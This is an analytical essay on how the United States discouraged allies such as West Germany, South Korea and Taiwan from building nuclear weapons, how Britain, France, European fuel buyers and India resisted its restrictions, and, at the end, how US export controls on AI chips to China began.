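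Kennedy also offered West Germans a place in the crews of a proposed Multilateral Force, with Washington keeping a veto over firing. He told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose was to make it harder for the Germans to press for weapons of their own. Moscow expected the opposite, and a Soviet diplomat warned that physical contact with the weapons would infect West Germany with "the nuclear disease". Britain and France also disliked the plan, and President Johnson let it drop in late 1964 and early 1965.

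This opened the way to a treaty with the Soviet Union, which would not accept a treaty if the fleet went ahead. It also removed the assurance that Bonn valued most. Miller notes that West Germany then again showed interest in the bomb, and that Gerzhoy does not specify how many troops or how much consultation would have been enough. Washington's substitute was the Nuclear Planning Group, set up in 1966, where allies could discuss nuclear strategy but not decide it. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that an American estimate that year concluded West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years.

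Alberque (2017) shows that American and Soviet negotiators wrote the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together so that NATO's existing arrangements, with American weapons on allied soil, would remain lawful while non-nuclear states would be barred from acquiring their own. This did not reassure West German conservatives. Strauss, by then finance minister, wrote to Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would fight the treaty. A background paper for Johnson's visit to Bonn that April, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), attributed the resistance to "a reluctance to relinquish for all time Germany's access to atomic military power" while Moscow still blocked German reunification.

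The sharpest American warning came in February 1968, when Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, spoke to Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat and Kiesinger's envoy. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and "might well be destroyed" in the period that followed. Gerzhoy's 2015 account of the 1960s depends heavily on this conversation. Jonas Schneider disputed that account in a published exchange with Gerzhoy, *Correspondence* (2016).

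There are good reasons to doubt that the warning produced the signature. Barzel left it out of his memorandum to Kiesinger. The Johnson administration had decided on "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion", and Kiesinger never signed. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes the consequences West German diplomats expected from a refusal. Kiesinger asked for their views in August 1968, after Soviet forces had crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia. The disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, expected the effects to be "objectively low", with some annoyance among American Democrats. The ambassador to NATO thought the alliance would benefit if the treaty failed. Both men opposed the treaty, so their estimates were probably too optimistic, but they would hardly have written this way if they had feared that the American army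 was about to leave.

American economic power also had disappointing results. The United States wanted West Germany to buy enough American weapons to cover the cost of stationing troops there, and hinted that it would otherwise withdraw them. In the first year, West Germany paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due under a 1964 agreement. The threat was hard to carry out because a withdrawal would have frightened the Germans and pleased the Soviet Union.

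The superpowers tried to persuade West Germany with concessions. They let Euratom inspectors apply the treaty's safeguards, which calmed fears that Soviet inspectors would spy on West German industry. They also limited the treaty to 25 years at first, and Washington stated that a future European federation could inherit French or British weapons. An election finally settled the matter. Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in October 1969 and wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, which treated the treaty as a test of good faith. West Germany signed on 28 November with a statement of its conditions and ratified in 1975. An American document credited the breakthrough partly to the "absence of pressure".

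Gerzhoy is right that American protection did not end West German interest in the bomb, and dependence did narrow Bonn's choices. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr wrote in 1968 that straining relations with "our protector" would be the more serious consequence of refusing to sign the Nonproliferation Treaty, and Kiesinger thought that a country could not hold out against a superpower forever. These remarks show a general awareness of weakness. There is less evidence that a particular threat changed a particular decision, and that evidence is stronger for the early 1960s than for the decision to sign the treaty.

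### South Korea and Taiwan

The same tools had a more visible effect in East Asia. In 1970 the Nixon administration told South Korea, with little consultation, that it would withdraw one of the two American divisions stationed there. President Park Chung-hee's government then began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. When American officials found out, they warned that South Korea could lose loans for its power reactors and damage its wider security relationship with the United States. Seoul cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

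In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, a plan he later suspended. South Korean scientists continued to break inspection rules on a small scale into the early 1980s. The United States had helped create the South Korean demand for a bomb that it then suppressed through pressure.

Taiwan began work on a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and had more reason to continue once Washington sought better relations with Beijing. American pressure stopped the programme in 1977. Taiwan resumed it secretly in the 1980s, and Washington made it close its main research reactor in 1988 after a senior scientist defected. Opposing proliferation in Taiwan also helped the United States in its rivalry with Moscow, because a Taiwanese bomb would have ruined the opening to China. The case shows that pressure can work on a dependent state,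 but it is poor evidence that inhibition was an aim separate from that rivalry.

### Why sanctions look like a failure

Sanctions have a bad record in the cases where the United States imposed them over a nuclear programme. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb anyway. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that these cases are the wrong measure. The governments that would suffer most from sanctions foresee them and never start a programme, so the United States is left to punish only those that do not mind sanctions much.

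Suppose that twenty governments would like a bomb. Fifteen trade heavily with the United States or rely on its soldiers, and would lose more from sanctions than they would gain from the weapon. The other five have little to lose. Once the threat of sanctions is believable, the fifteen never start a programme, while the five start one and continue despite being sanctioned. A researcher who studies only the cases where sanctions were imposed finds no successes in five attempts, even though the threat prevented three-quarters of the programmes.

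Miller tested the idea on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when the new laws were in force and Washington had begun to use them. If that is right, dependence on the United States should have made states less likely to seek the bomb especially after that date, and the statistics show that it did. They also show that sanctions mostly failed once imposed. Miller (2014), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, finds that the deterrent effect accounts for most of the fall in proliferation over time. The thesis allows for one kind of visible success, in which a dependent state underestimates the risk of sanctions and gives up as soon as the threat becomes clear. Taiwan fits that description. The same misjudgment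 may explain why West Germany took chances in the 1950s, when Washington had no reputation for punishing states that sought the bomb.

The number of new nuclear weapons programmes clearly fell after 1980. Nicholas Miller of Brown University counts nearly a dozen between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple since. A list compiled by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, as revised in 2012, uses a looser test and includes governments that only explored the idea. It has 24 states, excluding the two superpowers. Twenty-one first showed interest before 1980 and three afterwards: Algeria, Romania and Syria. None of the three was an American ally.

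The same list supports a simpler explanation, that most states never wanted the bomb. Twenty-four is a small share of the world's nearly 200 countries. John Mueller, a political scientist, argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that nuclear weapons have been so little use to their owners that few governments see a reason to have them. Etel Solingen, another political scientist, links the choice to domestic politics. She argues that leaders who depend politically on trade and foreign investment avoid a programme that would frighten investors, while leaders who rely on economic isolation are freer to pursue one.

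Solingen's argument is harder for Miller to answer. Countries that trade a lot with the United States tend to have outward-looking governments, so dependence and restraint might be correlated even if none of those governments considered American sanctions. The timing helps Miller, because if dependence only reflected a preference for trade, its link to restraint should not have strengthened in the late 1970s. But Julia Macdonald points out in the 2019 reviews that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales after India's 1974 test, and that its effect is hard to separate from that of sanctions. Andrew Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which held back its own allies.

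Most countries never sought the bomb because they had neither the industry nor the enemies to make one worth considering, so American policy had nothing to prevent there. The policy mattered in perhaps twenty or thirty states that could have built a weapon and had a reason to. Lack of demand can't explain why South Korea and Taiwan stopped, for example, because both plainly wanted the bomb. Nearly half of the American protégés that Gerzhoy counts showed an interest in the bomb, but only Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan kept one.

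Some scholars give the United States more credit than this. Matthew Fuhrmann reads Miller's book as implying that there would be far more than nine nuclear states without American policy. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, reviewed by Amadae, Miller and colleagues, argues that the nonproliferation regime did more than any other factor to keep the number in single digits, and credits American leadership for the regime. The documents support the smaller claim that American pressure stopped two programmes and discouraged several others.

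### Bombs in the basement

Some friends of the United States got the bomb despite American opposition. In a 2015 article, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller studied three of them: Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. They found that Washington tried to prevent each programme and, when that failed, pressed the three governments to hide their weapons and not to test, transfer or use them. A hidden bomb puts less pressure on neighbours to respond and spares the United States a public failure.

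Israel's bargain lasted longest. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would not test or declare its weapons, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. South Africa prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977 and abandoned it under American and other foreign pressure, but later built six bombs in secret. It took them apart around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991.

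Pakistan was the hardest case. Carter cut off aid in 1979 under the new laws. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Washington set the nuclear objection aside, as Harold Brown acknowledged. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid and asked it in return not to test. From 1985, Congress required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and the aid stopped. Pakistan first tested in May 1998, two weeks after India tested again.

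Rabinowitz and Miller take these cases as proof of a continuous policy. Macdonald accepts that Washington went further than people usually think, but finds that their article does not overturn the older view that it was softer on allies it needed. The timing in Pakistan supports Macdonald, since Washington's objection to Pakistan's nuclear program faded when the war in Afghanistan began and returned when it ended. Washington also had no settled method for such cases. In 1999 a commission created by Congress concluded that the government called proliferation a paramount security concern but still lacked long-term strategies for individual countries. Sokolski (2000) starts from this finding in *Prevailing in a Well-Armed World*.

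Gavin's definition of inhibition nonetheless includes limiting the consequences of a bomb, and by that standard these were partial successes. No one has openly tested a weapon in the Middle East, and Pakistan had the means to build a bomb for about fourteen years before it tested one.

### Iran

Under Miller's theory, Iran is the kind of state likely to resist American pressure. It has traded little with the United States since its 1979 revolution and hosts no American troops that could be withdrawn. The 2015 agreement offered Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions while Iran was keeping to the limits. From 2021, Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

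Here too, threats must come with an assurance that the punishment will end if the government yields, or it has no reason to do so. Miller (2019) recommended prompt and substantial sanctions relief, with export credits if necessary, and giving the nuclear issue priority over other disputes instead of waiting for Iran to change all its conduct. Libya set a discouraging precedent. Muammar Gaddafi gave up a weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

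In June 2025, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in by bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. The attacks delayed the programme by destroying centrifuges, but they couldn't remove Iran's technical knowledge. Before the attacks, Iran already had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran responded in July by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer tell where the uranium was or how far the programme had got. In September, Britain, France and Germany restored the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted.

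### Does Washington still hold back its allies?

In public, the United States has continued to discourage its allies from building nuclear weapons. When President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea might build its own, the Biden administration responded much as Johnson's had to the West Germans. It created a joint group for nuclear consultation and obtained a renewed commitment to the NPT from South Korea. In 2025 the US Department of Energy also added South Korea to its list of "sensitive countries", which subjects visiting scientists to closer checks, although officials attributed the listing to the handling of information at laboratories.

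The Trump administration has been more permissive about technology that can be used to make a bomb. In November 2025 it endorsed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. In the 1970s the United States had kept reprocessing out of South Korea. The new position may lead to nothing, since any plant would need further agreement and would operate under inspection. But a plant would shorten the time South Korea needs to build a weapon, and polls regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans favour having one.

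European allies have mostly looked for another protector. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament in March 2025 that Poland should consider options related to nuclear weapons, and Friedrich Merz, shortly before becoming Germany's chancellor, proposed talks on sharing French and British protection. Merz's proposal is closer to Adenauer's arrangement with Paris than to a German weapons programme, but Kennedy had threatened to withdraw American troops even over Adenauer's arrangement. A German bomb would break both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification.

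Researchers have found it hard to show that American demands for allies to pay more for defence make those allies want the bomb, partly because Washington is careful about which allies it presses. *The End of Inhibition?* predicts that a relatively weaker United States will have more trouble making and keeping nonproliferation deals, and will have to "pay more" for those it gets. Threats of abandonment are also weaker against an ally that expects the Americans to leave anyway, because it gives up much less by building a bomb. Kennedy's threat to leave had force because West Germans believed that the troops would otherwise stay.

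## How did allies and others resist nuclear restrictions?

Kennedy's threat to withdraw American troops put pressure on West Germany because it had no bomb, no second protector and the Warsaw Pact on its border. Other governments had more room to resist. Between 1946 and 2008, Britain, France, a group of European fuel buyers and India all faced American limits on nuclear technology, and all got around at least some of them. The limits seldom created a country's nuclear ambitions, but they did affect how it pursued them and whom it depended on afterwards.

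### Britain and the McMahon Act

Andrew Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb. By September 1941 Winston Churchill and his military chiefs had accepted a scientific report that recommended one. But wartime Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, so in August 1943 it merged its effort with the American one under the secret Quebec Agreement. The agreement also barred each country from using the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides ended it, but Roosevelt never told anyone in the US government about this second agreement.

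Congress knew nothing of these promises when it considered the bill that became the McMahon Act, the 1946 law that closed off American nuclear information. The first draft allowed some exchange with foreigners. Then, in February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist from the wartime project. The section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and the final law made the worst breaches punishable by death.

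Prime Minister Clement Attlee's government was nearly bankrupt. In October 1946 the finance and trade ministers argued that the country could not afford the £30–40 million that a uranium enrichment plant would cost over five years. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, overruled them, saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The British Academy's *Chronology* records that Attlee and five other ministers, not including the two who had objected, authorized work on the weapon itself on 8 January 1947, at the only meeting their committee ever held.

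The McMahon Act does not seem to have produced the British bomb, because Britain was already moving toward one when it passed. Attlee had told colleagues about three weeks after Hiroshima that the answer to an atomic bomb was another atomic bomb, and ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the Act. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, points instead to vulnerability and an "aspiration to independence". NATO was still more than two years away, so no American promise covered London. The Act closed off the cheaper course of continuing the partnership, but it came too late to keep the knowledge from Britain, whose scientists were already coming home from Los Alamos. American officials knew that this made Britain the country most likely to build the next bomb.

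Britain could bargain with the United States because it was receiving half the uranium shipped from the Congo while the American programme ran short, and because it still had its veto under the Quebec Agreement. In early 1948 it gave up the veto and released uranium in return for some technical information. Once Washington had the uranium, the two governments disagreed over the information. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a senior British scientist who had spied for Moscow, ended the arrangement in February 1950.

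Britain tested its own bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952. Less than a month later the United States exploded a hydrogen device, so the British had to develop a new weapon to catch up. Hydrogen bombs draw much of their power from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb Britain had tested. Britain's first hydrogen test, in May 1957, reached only 300 kilotons, less than a third of its target. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also reach American cities. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to propose pooling their efforts, and within three weeks of the launch Eisenhower had agreed to seek a change in the law. Britain exploded a 1.8-megaton bomb on 8 November. Congress amended the Act in June 1958, and the two governments signed a cooperation agreement a few days later.

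The amended law let Washington share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, and only Britain qualified. The exemption thus rewarded the conduct that the original McMahon Act had tried to discourage. Leonard Owen, a leading engineer in the British programme, called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because being excluded had forced the British to think for themselves, according to the UK Defence Journal.

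But Britain's independence was brief. It abandoned its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 after spending about £60 million on it, according to a record of Macmillan's talks with Kennedy (National Security Archive, 1962). It ordered an American missile instead. When Kennedy cancelled that missile in December 1962, Britain had to ask for another, the submarine-launched Polaris. At a meeting on New Year's Eve, the minister Edward Heath said the affair had shown the public "the extent of our dependence on the United States". The defence minister replied that Britain could not afford to develop a fallback from scratch. Britain had gone from exclusion to partnership in sixteen years, but its missiles would be made in the United States.

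### France's bomb and France's computers

France got no such exemption, although it too had worked on its own. Washington refused to give it a missile guidance system in 1958 and 1959. France tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Charles de Gaulle refused to place French nuclear forces under NATO, and American officials feared that the French example would make the two Germanys want bombs too.

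Lyndon Johnson's administration made the policy general on 20 April 1964. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) barred any help to France in developing nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them. The ban covered sales of equipment and exchanges between private companies, even through third parties, if they would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort. The memorandum exempted states that assigned their nuclear forces to NATO, as Britain had promised to do with Polaris. The wording suggests that its drafters hoped to delay the French force and raise its cost, but did not expect to prevent it.

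The ban covered computers because weapon designers depend on them to simulate how a bomb's metal and fuel compress and heat up within millionths of a second, which reduces the number of test explosions they need. France's atomic energy commission, which ran both the weapons programme and civilian research, wanted the fastest machine of the day, the CDC 6600, which the American company Control Data had announced in 1964. The United States refused in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013).

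In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a French computer industry around a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). Many accounts treat the refusal as the cause of the plan because the two came so close together. There is some truth in this, since the refusal showed that a foreign government could hold up a French national project by withholding a single machine, and the plan's sponsors could point to that.

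France would very likely have had a programme like Plan Calcul without the computer denial, though the denial probably helped to get it adopted and funded. Mounier-Kuhn notes that the plan aimed at medium-sized machines for business and administration, and that its proposals for a very large computer stayed vague. CII's best machine was meant to compete with IBM's mid-range models and could not have replaced a CDC 6600. Another French grievance fits the plan better. In 1964 the American firm General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, which left the country without a large manufacturer of its own. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, places the programme within de Gaulle's wider policy of national independence.

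France also got its computer without waiting for the plan. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, reached a compromise with the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler. Washington kept the ban for the weapons division of the atomic energy commission but lifted it for the civilian side, which received a CDC 6600 a year later.

It is easier to judge how much this slowed the French hydrogen bomb. France took eight and a half years to get from its first fission test to its first hydrogen test, in August 1968, while China took less than three. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, Billaud and Journé (2008) blame the delay on a defence ministry that refused to pay for the research and on scientists who lacked the central idea. The weapons laboratory already had a powerful IBM computer. In 1965 the head of its fusion group wanted to devote all its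 computing power to a new program, and Pierre Billaud, who ran the laboratory, removed him because Billaud thought the problem was conceptual. The idea came in April 1967, when Michel Carayol proposed using X-rays from a fission explosion to compress the fusion fuel. That September a British scientist's hint persuaded the French that Carayol was right. Billaud had reason to defend his own decisions, but China's quick success with less computing power supports his account.

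The Nixon administration concluded that it could not stop the French programme and might as well gain influence over it. The French asked for help with missiles in December 1969, and Nixon and President Georges Pompidou reached an understanding two months later. American documents summarized in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik* (2011), a Danish chronology, show that the secret aid included computer exports from 1971. It later extended to "negative guidance", in which the French described a warhead design and the Americans told them if they were on the wrong track. This let Washington help without handing over designs, which the McMahon Act still forbade.

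The 1964 memorandum still applied after the policy behind it had ended, so when the French weapons division ordered a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, officials in the Commerce and State departments were reluctant to license the sale. IBM protested that Washington had told it for years not to bid for such work. Fowler had justified the ban partly by the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but in a 1975 paper, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt found little basis for reading the treaty that way. The following spring, Henry Kissinger asked for an exception. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that a refusal would offend the French and lead them to combine several weaker American computers they already owned, while slowing their weapons work only "somewhat".

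By then France was independent in weapons, on which it had spent the most, but not in computers. CII depended on state money and orders, and in 1976 it merged with Bull, which was controlled by another American company, Honeywell.

### Fuel from Urenco and Eurodif

American influence over civilian nuclear power came from its supply of enriched uranium. Until the early 1970s, the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-communist countries bought, using three plants built for its bomb programme. It sold the fuel cheaply, on conditions that included inspections and limits on what buyers could do with it afterwards. This discouraged other countries from building their own enrichment plants, which were expensive, since they could buy American fuel for less.

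In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission began requiring customers to commit to buying enriched uranium about eight years before delivery. In mid-1974, with its capacity fully booked, it stopped taking new orders and left some foreign buyers with only conditional contracts. The cause was a domestic argument over who should build the next enrichment plant. The Nixon administration wanted private companies to build it, but none was ready to. The reason made little difference to utilities with half-finished reactors. Political interruptions came later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the president to renegotiate existing agreements and seek an American veto over reprocessing of the fuel.

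Europeans already had two projects under way. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to enrich uranium jointly with centrifuges, and their company became Urenco. The three had developed the machines largely on their own, and the United States had earlier persuaded the Dutch and the West Germans to keep their research secret. France led the rival Eurodif, formed in 1973 with Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden. It used the older method of gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Its plant at Tricastin in southern France opened in 1979 and could eventually supply enriched uranium for about 90 large reactors, while using the electricity output of roughly three.

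Urenco therefore can't have been a response to the 1974 shortage. Its founders wanted a share of a growing industry and did not want to depend on one seller. The shortage brought both companies customers and made their governments more willing to pay. The Soviet Union also gained, enriching uranium for French and West German utilities from the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s the American share of the non-communist market had fallen from nearly 100 percent to about half. American unreliability was only part of the reason. The American diffusion plants also used around fifty times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same work, and their prices rose with the cost of power. The last of the three diffusion plants closed in 2013, and American utilities have since relied on imports and a Urenco plant in New Mexico.

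A second source of fuel also let the Europeans refuse American terms. Euratom would not accept the veto that the 1978 law required. Presidents signed an order every year from 1980 to keep the trade going rather than cut off fuel to NATO allies. The orders continued until a new agreement in 1995 gave the Europeans long-term consent to reprocess.

Pooling enrichment especially suited West Germany, because a purely national plant would have alarmed its neighbours. Under the Almelo treaty, each of the three governments could block decisions, and none could use the plants to make material for weapons. The partners gave up some control in return for a project that others would tolerate. Iran's experience shows how much control can matter. Iran lent the French programme $1 billion in the 1970s and took an indirect share of about 10 percent in Eurodif, but received no enriched uranium after the 1979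 revolution. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich at home.

Urenco also harmed nonproliferation more than any American refusal had helped it. From 1972 to 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He copied centrifuge designs and supplier lists and took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's bomb.

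### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India objected to the basic rule of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep nuclear arms. China had tested in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, so the treaty would have permanently accepted China's bomb and forbidden India's. Indira Gandhi's government refused to sign in 1968. Thirty years later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, made the best-known version of this objection in a *Foreign Affairs* essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The title compared the treaty to South Africa's system of racial rule, with one law for the privileged and another for everyone else.

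On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water. The test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and led Canada to end nuclear cooperation with India. The 1978 American law then stopped fuel for the Tarapur power station near Bombay, although the United States had promised to supply it until 1993. In 1982 the United States let France take over the deliveries, which kept the reactors running without changing American law.

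For the rest of its programme India copied the Canadian reactor design, which runs on natural uranium. This was a shrewd choice under embargo because India needed no enriched fuel from other countries. The bans extended well beyond reactors. In the 1980s India wanted an American Cray supercomputer, but the United States, worried about weapons work, allowed only a less powerful model for weather forecasting. India set up a state centre in 1988 to build its own supercomputers and unveiled the first, PARAM 8000, in 1991. It used British chips that India could buy freely, so the achievement was making many ordinary parts work together. When a Cray sale to India collapsed, Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against proliferation, argued that India's home-built computer vindicated the denial, because a country that can make a pistol has not earned the right to buy an assault rifle. By that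 reasoning, a control succeeds if it leaves the target with something worse.

India's rocket program gives an idea of how long restrictions can delay a country. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's sale of cryogenic engines to India. These engines burn very cold liquid fuels and can lift heavy satellites. Russia then agreed to sell India a few finished engines without the technology, and India first flew its own successfully in 2014. India did become self-reliant, but about two decades late, even with a large, well-funded state agency doing the work.

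India has little good uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half capacity for lack of fuel. It had also tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998, and the United States had responded with new sanctions. Yet within a few years President George W. Bush had decided that a large democracy next to China was worth more as a partner. In July 2005 he and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a bargain. India would separate its military from its civilian nuclear facilities and put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection. In return, the United States would seek to have India treated as an exception.

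The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out at first. The group granted India the exemption on 6 September 2008, after India repeated that it would not test again unless circumstances changed. Congress approved the American agreement weeks later. India could now import uranium and reactors without joining the treaty or giving up any warheads, and it could save its scarce domestic uranium for the eight reactors closed to inspectors. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* calls the Indian deal a very different type of partnership from the French one. Washington secretly helped France improve its weapons but offered India only civilian trade.

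Defenders of the exemption said that it brought most of India's reactors under inspection, which thirty years of refusing India nuclear trade had not done. Critics replied that India had received the benefits of the treaty without promising, as its members had, not to build a bomb. Pakistan asked for the same terms, but Washington refused because of Khan's nuclear sales to other countries and because Pakistan had less to offer. The argument for exempting India had been that it was now too useful to exclude, not that the rule was unfair.

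### What made resistance possible

These governments resisted by building their own technology, pooling efforts with others, bargaining for an exemption or evading the restrictions. Several programmes used more than one of these methods.

Building a bomb independently took scientists, money and a government willing to spend heavily for prestige as well as security. Britain and France had all three by 1950, and India by the 1970s. National pride mattered most in keeping a programme going once its cost had become hard to justify. France could build a bomb whatever the price, but pride helped less with commercial products such as computers, which a French company had to sell in competition with IBM.

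For states that relied on American protection, a joint project was safer than a national one because the United States could less easily treat it as a step towards a bomb, but it required partners with the skill to contribute. Brazil had neither a joint project nor such partners, so it looked for a rival supplier. In 1975, after the United States made its supply of fuel for Brazil's planned reactors conditional, Brazil ordered eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany resisted American pressure to cancel the deal, but the enrichment method it sold proved impractical, and Brazil's navy eventually developed centrifuges in a secret programme.

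An alternative seller could weaken a restriction without breaking the rules. In March 1976 Kissinger pressed France over its plan to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. The foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, replied that the sale met the guidelines suppliers had just agreed on and called the American campaign "tendentious", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. France withdrew only in 1978. South Korea had given up a similar French plant under American pressure in January 1976. France was equally willing to sell to both countries, and the difference was that American troops were defending South Korea.

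The United States exempted countries that had made refusal pointless or had something it wanted more than it wanted to enforce the restrictions. Britain had a hydrogen bomb and could contribute to the response to Sputnik, and India was useful because it bordered China. Nuti noted in the H-Diplo/ISSF forum that Washington put its wider strategy first during the Cold War, and governments seeking exemptions seem to have understood this. Attlee appealed to wartime promises and got very little, while Macmillan got almost everything he asked for because of his timing.

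States that faced great danger without a firm security guarantee evaded the restrictions. Israel told American officials in 1960 that the reactor France was building for it at Dimona was a textile plant, and later hid an underground reprocessing plant from American visitors. Pakistan bought centrifuge parts one by one from European firms, because export lists covered complete machines but often not their components. Both needed exporters who were either sympathetic or careless. Evasion was cheaper than building everything at home, but it left the programme open to exposure and sanctions. Pakistan could bear these only while the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.

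Most American allies did none of this. Of NATO's sixteen members at the end of the Cold War, only the United States, Britain and France had built nuclear weapons. Canada had taken part in the wartime project and had reactors and trained scientists, yet it declared in December 1945 that it did not intend to make a bomb. Italy, Australia and the Netherlands also signed the treaty, though they complained to varying degrees.

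Governments that complied with the restrictions could still bargain over them. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and took six years to ratify it. In 1977 the Carter administration tried to keep it from opening a reprocessing plant at Tokai, but gave way after months of argument. Japan had pointed out that it had no oil and had obeyed every rule. An agreement in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to reprocess for thirty years. Japan now legally owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France and all of it open to inspectors. That would be enough for more than 5,000 bombs, at the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb.

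## Which AI chips does the United States keep from which countries?

The United States built up its controls on nuclear fuel and equipment over decades, but its controls on AI chips date only from October 2022, and officials have revised them every year since. China has been the main target throughout, although one version would have rationed chips to most of the world, including 19 of NATO's 32 members. The version in force since 19 November 2026 targets fewer countries but also covers data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad.

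### How the bureau measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. It does about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same TPP. Multiplying by length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by choosing longer or shorter numbers.

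TPP leaves out the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips, both of which matter a great deal. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so a chip with a low TPP and fast memory can still run large models well.

### China, 2022 to 2024

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip in Chinese data centres, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. The bureau also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and it claimed authority over many foreign-made products that depended on American technology.

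The bureau gave a military reason for the rule, saying in a press release quoted in JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* that China was using such items to build advanced weapons. But the rule covered every Chinese buyer, including online shops and universities. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes this breadth to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces can draw on the best commercial technology. If that is right, a ban on military customers alone would achieve little. The same analysis says one aim of the rule was to "strangle" the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries, which goes well beyond the official explanation.

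Nvidia soon got around the limits by slowing the links on its chips to 400 gigabytes a second and selling them to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the bureau put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The controls on factory equipment also fell short. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using a more advanced process than those controls were supposed to allow.

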